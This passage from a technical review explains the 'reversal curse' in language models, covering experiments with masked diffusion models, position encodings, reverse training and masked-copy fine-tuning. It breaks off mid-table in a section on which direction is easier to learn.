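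To test their conjecture, Wang and Sun first replaced each person's name with a single vector unique to that person. They trained standard transformers to predict the vector for the second person in a fact from the first person and the relation. For one group of people, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so that the models could learn which relations were inverses. For another group, it contained each fact in only one direction, and Wang and Sun tested the models on the other. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second.

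This seems to contradict the 24-layer test by Zhu and colleagues, which also used one token per name and showed the model other pairs in both directions. But Wang and Sun worked at a much larger scale, with between 2,500 and 100,000 people in the first group, compared with 140 pairs in the earlier test, and up to three million training steps. Scores generally rose with the number of people. Neither study shows which difference matters, but together they suggest that a model may need very many examples to learn that one relation is the inverse of another.

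The researchers then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten people sharing each token. Standard left-to-right models now got none of the reverse facts right, whatever their depth. They failed even when they used the same vectors for reading and writing tokens, so matching single tokens was not enough.

Next, Wang and Sun had the model predict a vector representing the person instead of the tokens of the name. The lower layers turn each name into a vector, and the upper layers predict the vector that those same lower layers produce for the answer. Training rewards predictions that are closer to the right person's vector than to those of other people in the same batch. Bob now has the same vector whether he is the subject or the answer. The design is a version of the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 for other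 reasons.

With one lower and one upper layer, this model scored 0.86 on reverse facts that it had never seen. But the score fell to 0.23 with three lower and 18 upper layers, and it also fell when more people shared each part of a name. Wang and Sun attribute this to a second problem, which they call entanglement. Suppose that α and β list how strongly each neuron in a layer responds to the names of persons a and b. If g_a and g_b are the gradients, which measure how the loss depends on each person's vector, then a training step of size η changes a's vector by

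−η‖α‖² g_a − η(α·β) g_b

The first term is the intended change. The second comes from what the model is learning about b, and it grows with the overlap between the two names. Two people called Smith would interfere with each other just because they share a surname.

A layer with separate storage for each name removes the overlap, and adding it improved the results considerably. A wider network with nearly the same number of weights as the model with this layer helped only a little, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. Adding the layer to a standard model that predicts tokens had no effect, which suggests that inconsistency has to be fixed first.

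Wang and Sun also show that reversal is useful for more than answering trivia. Given that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y is Z, a model can work out that the sum is 8, but to store the result as a fact about Z it has to reverse "8 is Z" into "Z is 8". Their modified model could often do this using facts stored in its weights, while standard models could not.

Their solution depends on a great deal of outside knowledge. The designers have to tell the network where each name begins and ends, and the storage layer assumes that every name belongs to exactly one person and would be a hindrance if one person had two names. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they have not solved the problem for ordinary text, which has pronouns, nicknames and descriptions. The model also saw thousands of other facts in both directions, so it learned to apply a known rule to new people rather than discovering from forward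 sentences alone that facts can be reversed.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

In all three explanations, a forward sentence does not directly train the reverse answer, so any improvement in that answer must come from weights that both directions share. The table of Zhu and colleagues describes a network where the two directions share no weights. The identity bridge and the JEPA design each create shared weights, and both bring together representations that ordinary training keeps apart.

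The explanations make different predictions. If separate weights fully explained the failure, showing a model other facts in both directions would never help, and the results of Kim and colleagues and of Wang and Sun are evidence against that as a general rule. The account of Ma and colleagues predicts that extra sentences and moderate weight decay can produce reversal in an unchanged network, which the binding account gives no reason to expect. The binding account predicts that depth and overlapping names make reversal harder, but a proof about a single layer with one token per name does not cover either effect.

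The binding account could explain the effect of name length in the Llama experiment, since Wang and Sun would expect trouble when a name has several parts. But a longer name is also harder to write, because the model has to get every token right.

A model can also reverse facts without a unified representation of them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that learn reversal by filling in hidden words. The models succeeded only when training made them predict the entity that the forward fact starts from (Alice in the example). Even then, the network appeared to store the two directions separately. The Llama model's 50% could likewise reflect a second stored fact about Alice and Bob, since one of its training sentences has "Alice" as the answer to a question about a wife.

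Changing a fact in one direction can show whether a model stores it once for both directions or separately for each. Kim and colleagues tried this on models that could reverse facts and models that could not. They edited each model so that a woman had a different husband, then asked about the new husband's wife and children. Both kinds of model learned the edit, but the related answers usually changed to match in the models that could reverse facts and almost never did in the others.

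## Masked and diffusion models and the reverse query

A left-to-right model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" never has to predict Alice from Bob. A masked diffusion model does, because its training hides words at random and makes the network predict them from the words still visible. If the direction of training causes the reversal curse, masked diffusion models should show less of it, and they do, though part of the failure remains.

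### Training by hiding tokens

Much of the research on this question uses LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion weights, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. For each training passage, the program draws a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It replaces each token with a special mask token with probability t, and the network, which has no causal mask, predicts all the hidden tokens at once. The loss is

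loss = average of (1/t) × Σ −ln p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

The sum runs over the hidden positions i, and the average runs over random choices of t and of which tokens to hide. Dividing by t keeps passages with more hidden tokens from dominating the total.

The four-text language from the first section shows what this loss teaches. On the text ab, the program hides both tokens with probability t², only a with probability t(1 − t), and only b with the same probability. Dividing by t and averaging over all values of t gives

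loss on ab = ½ [−ln P(a) − ln P(b | a)] + ½ [−ln P(b) − ln P(a | b)]

The first bracket is the loss of a forward model, and the second is the loss of a backward model. The formula therefore contains −ln P(a | b), the term that left-to-right training lacks. For longer texts, the loss averages over all orders of prediction in the same way. A real network's predictions in different orders don't agree exactly, so the loss is an upper bound on the negative log probability of the text.

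To turn LLaDA into a chat model, Nie and colleagues then trained it on prompts with replies, and hid tokens only in the replies.

### Writing in several steps

To write a reply, the program places a chosen number of mask tokens after the prompt. In each denoising step, the network predicts every hidden token, and the program keeps some of the predictions and hides the rest again. With eight tokens and four steps, it keeps two predictions in each step, so six tokens are still hidden after the first. In principle, it should randomly choose which predictions to keep, but Nie and colleagues often got better results by keeping the most probable ones.

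Using fewer steps is faster but less accurate, because the network predicts the tokens within a step independently. If it filled in both tokens of the small language in one step, it would choose a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.5, so it would produce ab with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4. With two steps, the second choice can depend on the first.

LLaDA's chat version needs some left-to-right order to write well. Its training replies ended in long runs of end-of-text tokens, so it predicts these tokens with high confidence. A program that keeps the most confident predictions therefore fills the reply with them. The chat model scored 12.9% on a set of school mathematics problems this way, and 73.8% when the program divided the reply into blocks of 32 tokens and completed each block before starting the next.

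### How much better these models reverse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Factorization Curse* that the reversal curse is one case of a wider problem. A model could predict the tokens of a ten-token text in 3.6 million different orders, and left-to-right training covers only one. A model that predicts well in that order may do badly in any other. For example, a model might memorise a database that lists each footballer's name before their position and nationality, and still invent names when a user asks which players match a description.

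One experiment used pairs of invented keys and values, each several tokens long. The models learned all the pairs and saw some of the questions in both directions, and the test used the remaining questions. A left-to-right model found the value from the key 100% of the time and the key from the value 0% of the time. A masked model that hid a randomly drawn share of the tokens, which makes it a diffusion model, scored 100% in both directions.

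A masked model trained with a fixed share of tokens hidden, as BERT is, scored only 21% and 22%. One reason is that part of a long name usually stays visible and reveals the rest. Masking 15% of tokens hides all of a three-token name in only about one passage in 300, while drawing the share uniformly between 0 and 1 hides it in a quarter of passages. A model trained at one fixed share also generates text poorly when the share of hidden text differs from the one used in training.

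The main comparison used a different network design for each kind of training, but Kitouni and colleagues got consistent results when they also ran the experiments with one design throughout. That makes the training objective a more likely cause than the network design. They also checked that the diffusion model had not simply learned to swap the two sides of every statement. In chains of the form A to B to C, the diffusion model could always tell whether A or C came before B, which a model that swapped indiscriminately could not do.

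Its advantage was smaller on more natural text. On invented biographies, it found the right name from a birth date 68% of the time, compared with 0% for the left-to-right model, but it needed many times more training to do this than to answer in the forward direction. On facts from Wikipedia articles, it scored 7.9% on reverse queries and 11% on forward ones, while a left-to-right model of the same size scored 4.3% and 14%. Kitouni and colleagues point out that predicting any part of a text from any other part is much harder than predicting the next token.

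LLaDA made it possible to test a large model. Nie and colleagues took 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems and asked models to supply the next line or the preceding one, without further training. LLaDA scored 48.8% forward and 42.4% in reverse, GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%, and Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model with 7 billion weights, scored 75.9% and 38.0%. LLaDA got only about 22 more lines right than Qwen2.5 on the reverse task, though Nie and colleagues describe its lead as large. The gap between LLaDA's two scores is small mainly because its forward score is low. The three models also learned from different texts, so the test can't isolate the effect of training direction.

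Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned diffusion and left-to-right models on the same facts, each stated in one order only. Each cell below gives the accuracy in the trained order, then in the reverse order.

| Facts | LLaDA | Dream | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 76.7 / 48.3 | 62.0 / 50.0 | 89.9 / 0.5 |
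| Child to parent | 87.7 / 43.7 | 83.0 / 54.0 | 89.0 / 1.4 |
| T-REx, a set of mixed facts | 92.3 / 81.5 | 83.0 / 35.0 | 89.8 / 2.3 |

Comparing Dream with Qwen2.5 is especially informative because Dream's developers made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 into a diffusion model, as *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. One model answers about half of the reverse queries about parents and children, and the other answers almost none. The conversion changed the objective, removed the causal mask and added training text, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

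All these diffusion models have at most 8 billion weights. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) have since scaled the LLaDA family to 100 billion in *LLaDA2.0*.

### What random hiding leaves unexplained

The usual explanation is that random hiding trains the model in both directions. When the program hides Alice and leaves Bob visible, the model has to predict Alice from Bob, the same prediction the reverse query requires.

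Jeon and colleagues argue that this is incomplete. In simplified form, the training text is "Alice is Bob". Hiding Alice gives "[hidden] is Bob", with the gap before Bob, while the reverse query is "Bob is [hidden]", with the gap after him. A network could keep separate tables of what tends to come before each name and what tends to come after it. Training on "Alice is Bob" would then record Alice as coming before Bob but record nothing as coming after him. Such a network would predict every hidden word in its training text correctly and still fail the reverse query. To answer it, a network must have some way to transfer what it learned from one position to the other.

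### Stored evidence and attention

Jeon and colleagues look for the link in a transformer with one attention layer. For a gap at position i, the network compares the gap's query vector with the key vector of each position j to get attention weights αᵢⱼ, which add up to 1. It then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. A final matrix turns this sum into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

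All the steps after the shares are matrix multiplications, so they combine into a single table Y. The score for Alice at the gap is

score(Alice) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Y(xⱼ → Alice)

where xⱼ is the token at position j. Bob's part of this sum is

αᵢⱼ × Y(Bob → Alice)

The entry Y(Bob → Alice) measures how strongly Bob's presence counts in favour of Alice. It plays the same role as w(Bob, Alice), the entry that stayed at zero in the left-to-right model of the previous section. If the network uses position only when comparing queries with keys, this entry is the same wherever Bob appears in the text, and moving Bob to the other side of the gap changes only the share α.

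A training step on "[hidden] is Bob" changes Bob's row the way the forward sentence changed Alice's row in the left-to-right table, except that every change is multiplied by α. For example, if the table covers the six names from the three couples and starts at zero, the step size is 1, and half the attention is on Bob (α = 0.5), one step adds 0.42 to Y(Bob → Alice) and subtracts 0.08 from each of the other five entries in Bob's row.

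For the reverse query, we ignore any contribution from the other tokens. If half the attention again goes to Bob, the probability of Alice rises from 0.167 to 0.204, although the model has never seen a sentence in that order. If only a tenth of the attention goes to Bob, the network uses less of the same stored evidence, and the probability rises only to 0.174.

Jeon and colleagues prove that the effect always has this sign. They compare the gradients of the two losses with respect to Bob's row, which show how each prompt would change the row. The inner product of the gradients, which is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction, is

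α_f α_r [(1 − p_f)(1 − p_r) + Σ p_f(C) p_r(C)]

Here f marks the prompt in the trained order, and r marks the reverse prompt. The probabilities of Alice after these prompts are p_f and p_r, and the sum runs over all the wrong names C. Every term is positive, so a small enough step on Bob's row that lowers one loss also lowers the other. The proof doesn't cover the queries and keys, which also change during training and could help or hurt.

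In this account, Y(Bob → Alice) and Y(Alice → Bob) are separate entries, and masked training produces both because it sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other. No single record of the marriage has to work in both directions. This fits evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues that models trained to fill in hidden words store the two directions separately.

### The effect of position encodings

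The argument depends on how the network represents position. Attention alone ignores word order, so developers add one of several kinds of position encoding. Jeon and colleagues used this dependence to test their theory. They trained one-layer diffusion models on strings that contained a lowercase letter, its capital somewhere to the right, and zeros everywhere else, such as "d0D". They then put the capital first and had the models predict the lowercase letter.

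| Encoding | How it represents position | Reverse accuracy, length 10 | Reverse accuracy, length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | adds a vector for each position to the token's own vector | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | adds an amount that depends on distance to each attention score | 99.8% | 99.5% |

All the models scored above 97% in the trained order. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 99.83% in the trained order at length 10, and 0.00% in reverse.

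The three diffusion models had the same objective, data and size, so random hiding can't explain why their reverse accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%. The theory predicts the ranking. Unlike RoPE and ALiBi, an absolute encoding mixes position into the values, so what the model learns about a capital on the right only partly applies to the same capital on the left.

ALiBi and RoPE differ in how well they preserve attention when the order is reversed. Under ALiBi, moving the capital to the other side of the gap changes its attention score by a fixed amount and doesn't affect the match between query and key. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates the pairs at different speeds, from one radian per position down to about a ten-thousandth of a radian. The same move greatly changes the fast pairs but barely affects the slow ones, so the scores in the two orders should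 be similar but not equal.

Jeon and colleagues prove that the expected correlation between the two scores is at least 0.34 when the letters are equally far from the gap in both orders, at distances of up to 50 positions. The proof makes strong assumptions about how queries and keys vary. In nine trained models, one of these assumptions held for only 55 to 57% of the pairs, but the correlations the researchers measured directly were still strongly positive.

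A relative encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, is not enough on its own for a model to reverse facts. Zhu and colleagues found that left-to-right transformers also failed to reverse facts with a relative encoding or with no positional encoding. The encoding lets a model reuse evidence from B to A only if training has stored that evidence.

ALiBi's near-perfect score doesn't make it the best encoding for language, because a model could do well on this task by ignoring order. That would be a serious fault with sentences such as "Alice likes Bob". Jeon and colleagues caution that stronger reversal may hurt performance on tasks where order matters. Their theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", or how it avoids reversing statements that have no valid reverse.

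### From one layer to a full model

Jeon and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in LLaDA and Dream, both of which use RoPE. They fine-tuned the models on facts about parents and children in one order. The attention scores in the two orders were positively correlated, the gradients for the two orders pointed in broadly the same direction, and the probability of the correct answer in the reverse order rose during training. In LLaDA, that probability stayed below the probability in the trained order. The pattern was weaker and less consistent in Dream, perhaps because it began as a left-to-right model.

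These measurements are consistent with the theory, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment with the three encodings. The second and third measurements are nearly the same finding, because a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other when their gradients are aligned. Any explanation of why forward training helps with reverse queries would predict both. The correlation between attention scores is more specific to this theory, but Jeon and colleagues didn't change the encoding of the large models to see whether reversal got worse.

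Even in one layer, attending to the right word doesn't guarantee the right answer. Alice beats another name C only if

α [Y(Bob → Alice) − Y(Bob → C)] + (the same difference for every other token in the text, times its share) > 0

so the other tokens can outvote Bob. In the RoPE models, the capital received the largest share of attention in every reverse query tested. At length 10 its median share was 0.59, where an even split would give 0.1, yet these models answered fewer than half of the queries correctly. A full model also has many layers, further processing between them and repeated denoising steps, and each of these could strengthen or weaken the effect. The theory can explain why some knowledge carries over to the reverse query, but it can't predict how much.

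### The failure that remains

In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) examine the remaining errors. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", with tokens hidden at random. They then trained it to answer questions about the same facts in the same direction, hiding only the answer, and tested it with four questions.

| Question | Given | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
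| Who is A's parent? | A | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | A | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | B | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | B | A | 24.9% |

The 46.7% is close to the 43.7% that Jeon and colleagues found for the same direction. But the model did worse on the second question, which only rewords the first, than on either reverse question. Much of the drop from 92% therefore comes from unfamiliar wording rather than direction.

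The second stage of training may also have contributed. It always showed A and hid B, so it trained only one direction, much as left-to-right training does. It also made 50 passes through the data, compared with three in the first stage.

Reversal failed much more clearly on a second dataset, about companies and their chief executives. After training from company to person, LLaDA named the chief executive 83.7% of the time, and 77.8% when the question was reworded. When asked for the company, it was right only about 0.3% of the time. He and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the data. Another possible cause is that the second stage taught the model to answer only with people's names, which would hurt accuracy when the answer is a company but not when it is a parent or a child.

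He and colleagues propose three causes for the failures:

- The model fills in the parts of a name separately and can produce a garbled mixture, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn".
- The training data gives each fact in only one order.
- Nothing in the data tells the model that "parent" and "child" are inverse relations.

Their remedy, also called DiffER, addresses all three. It hides whole names at once, adds reversed versions of 200 of the facts, and trains the model to fill in the relation in sentences such as "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's [hidden]".

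The gains were small. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 49.8% on "Who is B's child?" and from about 0.3% to between 2 and 3% on the reverse questions about companies. The 200 reversed facts made up 13% of the parent–child set, so if the test included them, memorising them could have raised the score by more than the observed 3.1 points. Either the three causes account for only a small part of the failure, or the remedy does little to remove them.

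The same limit affects attempts to correct a fact in a trained diffusion model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a network that can answer in both directions and an edit that takes effect in both. Changing the weights to correct the answer to one question may have no effect on the reverse question, so the paper proposes an editing method that works from both sides of the statement.

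## Teaching a left-to-right model both directions

Turning a left-to-right model into a diffusion model takes a lot of further training. It takes less training to keep the network, the causal mask and the next-token loss, and change the training text so that the model sometimes has to predict the first half of a fact from the second.

The obvious way to teach a model both directions is to write out each fact in both orders. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (*Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, 2025) tried this with 94 Wikipedia articles on events too recent for their models to know much about. They had another language model write ten versions of each article, then fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on them. They scored each reply by the share of the right answer's words it contained. On questions that reversed the article's order,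 the model scored 28.2% after training on the original articles alone, 39.6% with rewordings that kept the order of the information, and 62.8% with rewordings that changed it.

Rewording requires a capable second model, and Pan and colleagues also had people check the results. Researchers have therefore looked for changes that need less writing. The table shows the main ones applied to one sentence, with slashes between the pieces a program has moved.

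| Change | Training text |
|---|---|
| None | Tom Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Words reversed | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise Tom |
| Words reversed, names intact | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Tom Cruise |
| Random segments reversed | Lee Pfeiffer / to Mary / in Syracuse / Tom Cruise was born |
| Phrases shuffled | in Syracuse / Tom Cruise / to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / was born |
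| Masked copy first | [hidden] [hidden] was born [hidden] Syracuse to Mary [hidden] Pfeiffer. Tom Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Inference added | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise |

### Reversing and shuffling

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The model processes both versions from left to right, so the backwards text is like a second language it has to learn. When the original text names Tom Cruise before Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the backwards version names her first, so the model is also trained to predict his name from hers.

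Reversing the order of all the words also teaches the model names backwards. Golovneva and colleagues showed this with the 100,000 invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li. After training with reversed words, a model given all six attributes of a person produced the right last name 99.3% of the time and the right full name 0.0% of the time. When a name-detecting program kept the names intact, the model produced the right full name 99.0% of the time. But it gave the right last name on its own only 0.3% of the time, because it had learned to write the first name before the last name.

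They also fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on invented celebrities. When the training text put names first, reversing the text but keeping names intact raised accuracy on the reverse query, from description to name, from 0.0% to 89.7%, while accuracy in the trained order barely changed, from 80.3% to 79.0%. When descriptions came first, the same method hardly helped, and the model recalled the description from the name only 6.0% of the time. A name detector doesn't recognise a description as a unit, so its words still appeared in reverse order.

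Cutting the text at random places and reversing the order of the pieces requires no detector. With pieces of up to 25 tokens, the model recalled 70.0% of the descriptions. A smaller model scored 70.7% with pieces of up to 25 tokens, 33.7% with up to ten and 10.7% with up to five. The pieces apparently have to be long enough to hold the whole answer, because the model has to be trained on the answer's words in their normal order after the cue.

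In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) split sentences by meaning instead. They first checked whether the training text needed to change. A Llama model trained on sentences like "A's father is B" answered "Whose child is A?" correctly 92.5% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 6.2% of the time. The model could evidently connect "father" with "child", so the obstacle was the order of the names. Prompting it with worked examples of the reasoning didn't raise the second score, which was 5.8%.

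In their method, a second language model divides each sentence into names and phrases. The training program then leaves the phrases in order, reverses them or shuffles them, each with a probability of one third, and puts tags around any sentence it has changed. Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose from 6.2% to 94.9%. On the answer-first instructions of Berglund and colleagues, which require the model to give a prescribed answer when asked the question, accuracy rose from 3% to 87%. It reached only 52% when the program shuffled and reversed fixed five-word pieces instead.

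### What rearranging the text costs

Guo and colleagues' method requires a language model to process every training sentence. It also weakened recall in the trained order, which fell from 100% to 90% on the instructions. These were fine-tuning experiments on short sentences, so they can't show how rearranging all of a model's training text would affect its general abilities.

Golovneva and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch. One was trained on 2 trillion tokens forwards. Another was trained on 1 trillion tokens forwards and the same tokens again in reversed random segments, which took the same amount of computing. The first averaged 49.4% on nine standard tests and the second 48.8%. A third model, trained on the 1 trillion tokens only forwards, averaged 47.5%. Reversal therefore helps a developer who has run out of new text, though training on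 new text works slightly better when it is available.

The gain on real reverse queries was modest. Given a celebrity's parent and ten tries at naming the celebrity, the forward model trained on 2 trillion tokens succeeded 3.9% of the time. The best reversed model succeeded 10.4% of the time. It was trained with names kept intact in 5% of its backwards text and every word reversed in the rest. Models of this size answer few such questions correctly in either direction.

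A more important limit is that reverse training did not help the model reverse facts it later learned in only one order. When Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned that reversed model on the invented celebrities in the ordinary way, it recalled 0.0% of the names from their descriptions, even though half of its original training had been on backwards text. Developers therefore have to use reverse training again whenever they add new facts.

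It also works only for the cues that the rearranged text provides. The model that recovered 99.0% of full names from six attributes recovered none from a birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes near the end of a reversed biography, after most of the attributes, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together.

### Putting a masked copy first

Pan and colleagues keep the text in its natural order and borrow the training task of diffusion models. Their prompt contains a passage with some tokens hidden and an instruction to restore them. The model then writes out the full original passage from left to right, and only this restored passage counts toward the loss. The share of hidden tokens varies at random between 5% and 95%, so the task changes each time the model trains on the same passage.

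In the example in the table, the model has to write "Tom Cruise" first, using only the words still visible in the copy, which include "Mary" and "Pfeiffer". The loss on his name therefore trains the model to predict the son from the mother, even though training keeps the causal mask and the sentence's original word order.

The table gives the results for reverse queries. All the models except LLaDA are the same Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the celebrity facts are those that put the name first.

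| Training | Celebrities | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| With paraphrases in the same order | 0.4 | 0.1 | 39.6 |
| Words reversed, names intact | 12.5 | 1.1 | 42.5 |
| Masked copy first | 94.9 | 59.8 | 93.0 |
| LLaDA, a diffusion model | 91.3 | 69.6 | 77.8 |

The masked copy also raised the score on forward queries, from 12.1% to 97.1% on biographies and from 37.7% to 98.0% on Wikipedia. A left-to-right model can therefore do about as well as a diffusion model of the same size. This suggests that much of the advantage of diffusion models comes from learning to restore hidden words rather than from the lack of a causal mask.

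The 12.5% for reversed text is far below the 89.7% that Golovneva and colleagues reported on the same kind of facts. Pan and colleagues applied reversal to a single wording of each fact, and even in the trained order the model scored only 63.7% on these celebrities and 18.0% on the biographies. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to reverse training, which may work much better with the celebrity dataset's 30 paraphrases.

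Two checks by Pan and colleagues support the explanation that the method works because it hides words. When they replaced the masked copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so putting varied text before the passage isn't enough. When they masked nothing, the method failed completely, because the model could copy the passage from the prompt without storing any of it.

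The main drawback is the extra computation. Each training example is about twice as long, which doubles the number of operations per step and raises peak memory from 38 to 51 gigabytes. Pan and colleagues write that the method makes up for this by converging more than twice as fast as the others, but their own fitted curves for the Wikipedia articles suggest the opposite. On forward questions, the rate was 0.0032 per step for the masked copy and 0.0069 for training with paraphrases (higher is faster). The masked copy reached a much higher final score but seems to have taken more steps to get there.

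### Using what the model can do in context

A left-to-right model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the same dataset in its prompt. They tested the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the right answer and to several wrong ones, without showing it the options.

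With the whole set of invented celebrities in its prompt, the model was almost always right on the reverse queries. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing among the four names. Some other celebrities in the training data appeared in both orders, so their names had followed descriptions. The fine-tuned model always preferred one of those names, whatever the description. A score near zero on this test therefore partly reflects a bias towards familiar answers, not only a missing link between the right name and its description.

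The gap was smaller for facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, copied from the real world but with invented words for everything. After fine-tuning alone, the model got reversals right somewhat more often than chance. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on the fact that eagles have wings, and could reach "eagles are a type of bird" through that association, without reversing the original statement.

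Their remedy is to have the model reverse the facts in context, which it does well, and then train it on what it writes. Their prompt includes the example "trillips are taller than zax", followed by inferences such as "zax are shorter than trillips". In a second prompt, they give the model the whole dataset and ask for conclusions that combine one document with the others. After fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences, the model nearly matched its in-context score on the celebrities and beat its in-context score on some of the other tests.

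This method produces ordinary sentences, and it can also teach conclusions that rearranging words would not produce. But the developer has to pay for the extra writing, and any mistaken inferences go into the training data too. The model also has to write the inference that a user will later need. Even with the added inferences, questions about a category remained hard when the training text gave only one fact about it. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model.

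Splitting documents into separate sentences before training also usually helped, probably for the same reason that part of the masked copy has to be hidden. If a fact and its reversal appear together in one training example, the model can predict the second from the first in context and has less need to store it.

Psychologists use the term "latent learning" for picking up information that is of no use for the present task but may be useful later. *Latent learning* (2025) traces the idea to experiments in the 1920s with rats exploring mazes, and proposes that memory of specific past experiences can make up for what learning in the weights lacks. A language model would bring an old training text back into its context when a question calls for it, so that it can reverse the fact there.

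### What a repaired model has stored

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact once and use it either way, or it might store each direction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared masked language models with left-to-right models trained on masked copies. Each dataset included many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn how relations reverse. The researchers then tested the models on facts that had appeared only in the forward direction.

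They then repeated the training with one change, which was never to hide the source, the entity that the forward fact starts from.

| Facts | Masked model | Left-to-right with masked copies | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, such as "A > B" | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons with invented words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

With this change, the models still processed both entities together in every example and could attend from one to the other. The left-to-right model even had to write out the source, but could copy it from the masked version. Neither kind of model learned to recall the source unless training required it to predict the source from the rest of the fact.

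The first two columns don't compare the methods fairly, because the masked model for the comparisons and celebrities was BERT, with 340 million weights, while the left-to-right model was Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The 45.0% still suggests that masked copies are less reliable than Pan and colleagues' 94.9% implies, although the two studies also scored answers differently.

In a related test, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on "A > B" and hid A or the relation, but never B. The model then never completed "A >" with B, although this was the trained order and B had been visible in every example. They point out that chat model developers often compute the loss only on the replies. A model trained this way may use what is in the prompts without learning to produce it.

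The successful models had learned more than an association between two words. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They produced the source only when it fit the relation.

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a representation of the fact that the forward and reverse queries share. They recorded the network's internal activity just before it answered each query and measured the cosine distance between the two patterns, which is zero when they point in the same direction. If both queries used one representation, their patterns should be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts. The two patterns were far apart in both kinds of model, and in the masked model the reverse of a fact looked much like an unrelated fact.

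Two patterns can be far apart and still have a regular relationship. In some networks, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". To look for such a relationship, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the pattern for each reverse query from the pattern for its forward query, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of its inputs, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The probe could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact in the left-to-right model, and it mostly failed to distinguish a reversal from a step to another fact about the same source in the masked model.

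Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries. They acknowledge that a linear probe would miss a nonlinear relationship between the two directions. Probing just before the answer is also a problem, because a network asked for Alice's husband is then preparing to write "Bob", while one asked for Bob's wife is preparing to write "Alice". The two activation patterns should differ even if both answers come from the same entry, and the difference would change from couple to couple. The model in which Kim and colleagues found a single matrix that worked for both "husband" and "wife" might fail this probe too.

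The ablation is stronger evidence because it tests how changing the training affects behaviour. It shows that a model needs to practise recalling the source, but the model could need that practice whether it stores one record for both directions or a separate record for each. Kim and colleagues' method of correcting a fact in one direction and checking whether the answer in the other changes would test these repaired models more directly.

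### Testing a model's knowledge from both sides

However the network stores a fact, testing in only one direction can be badly misleading about what the model knows. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model has memorised where a private person lives. If the training text gave the name before the address, the model may fail to say who lives at the address but give the full address when asked where the person lives. The failed query shows only that the address doesn't prompt the model to produce the name.

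Likewise, a model that correctly names Bob as Alice's husband may not identify him as her husband when a conversation begins with Bob. The cue also matters, since a model may name a person when given six attributes but not when given one. If a developer has trained a model to recall facts in both directions, the test should also include facts the model learned after that training, because the model trained on a trillion tokens backwards still could not reverse a new fact it learned forwards.

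## Which direction is easier to learn

Reversing the training text changes which half of a fact a model learns to recall. It might also change how well the model learns the text as a whole, though in theory it shouldn't. By the chain rule, a perfect left-to-right model and a perfect right-to-left model have the same total loss on every text. The 81 products of single digits from the first section illustrate this. The table gives the loss on each digit of 3 × 4 = 12 in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

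| Order of prediction | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
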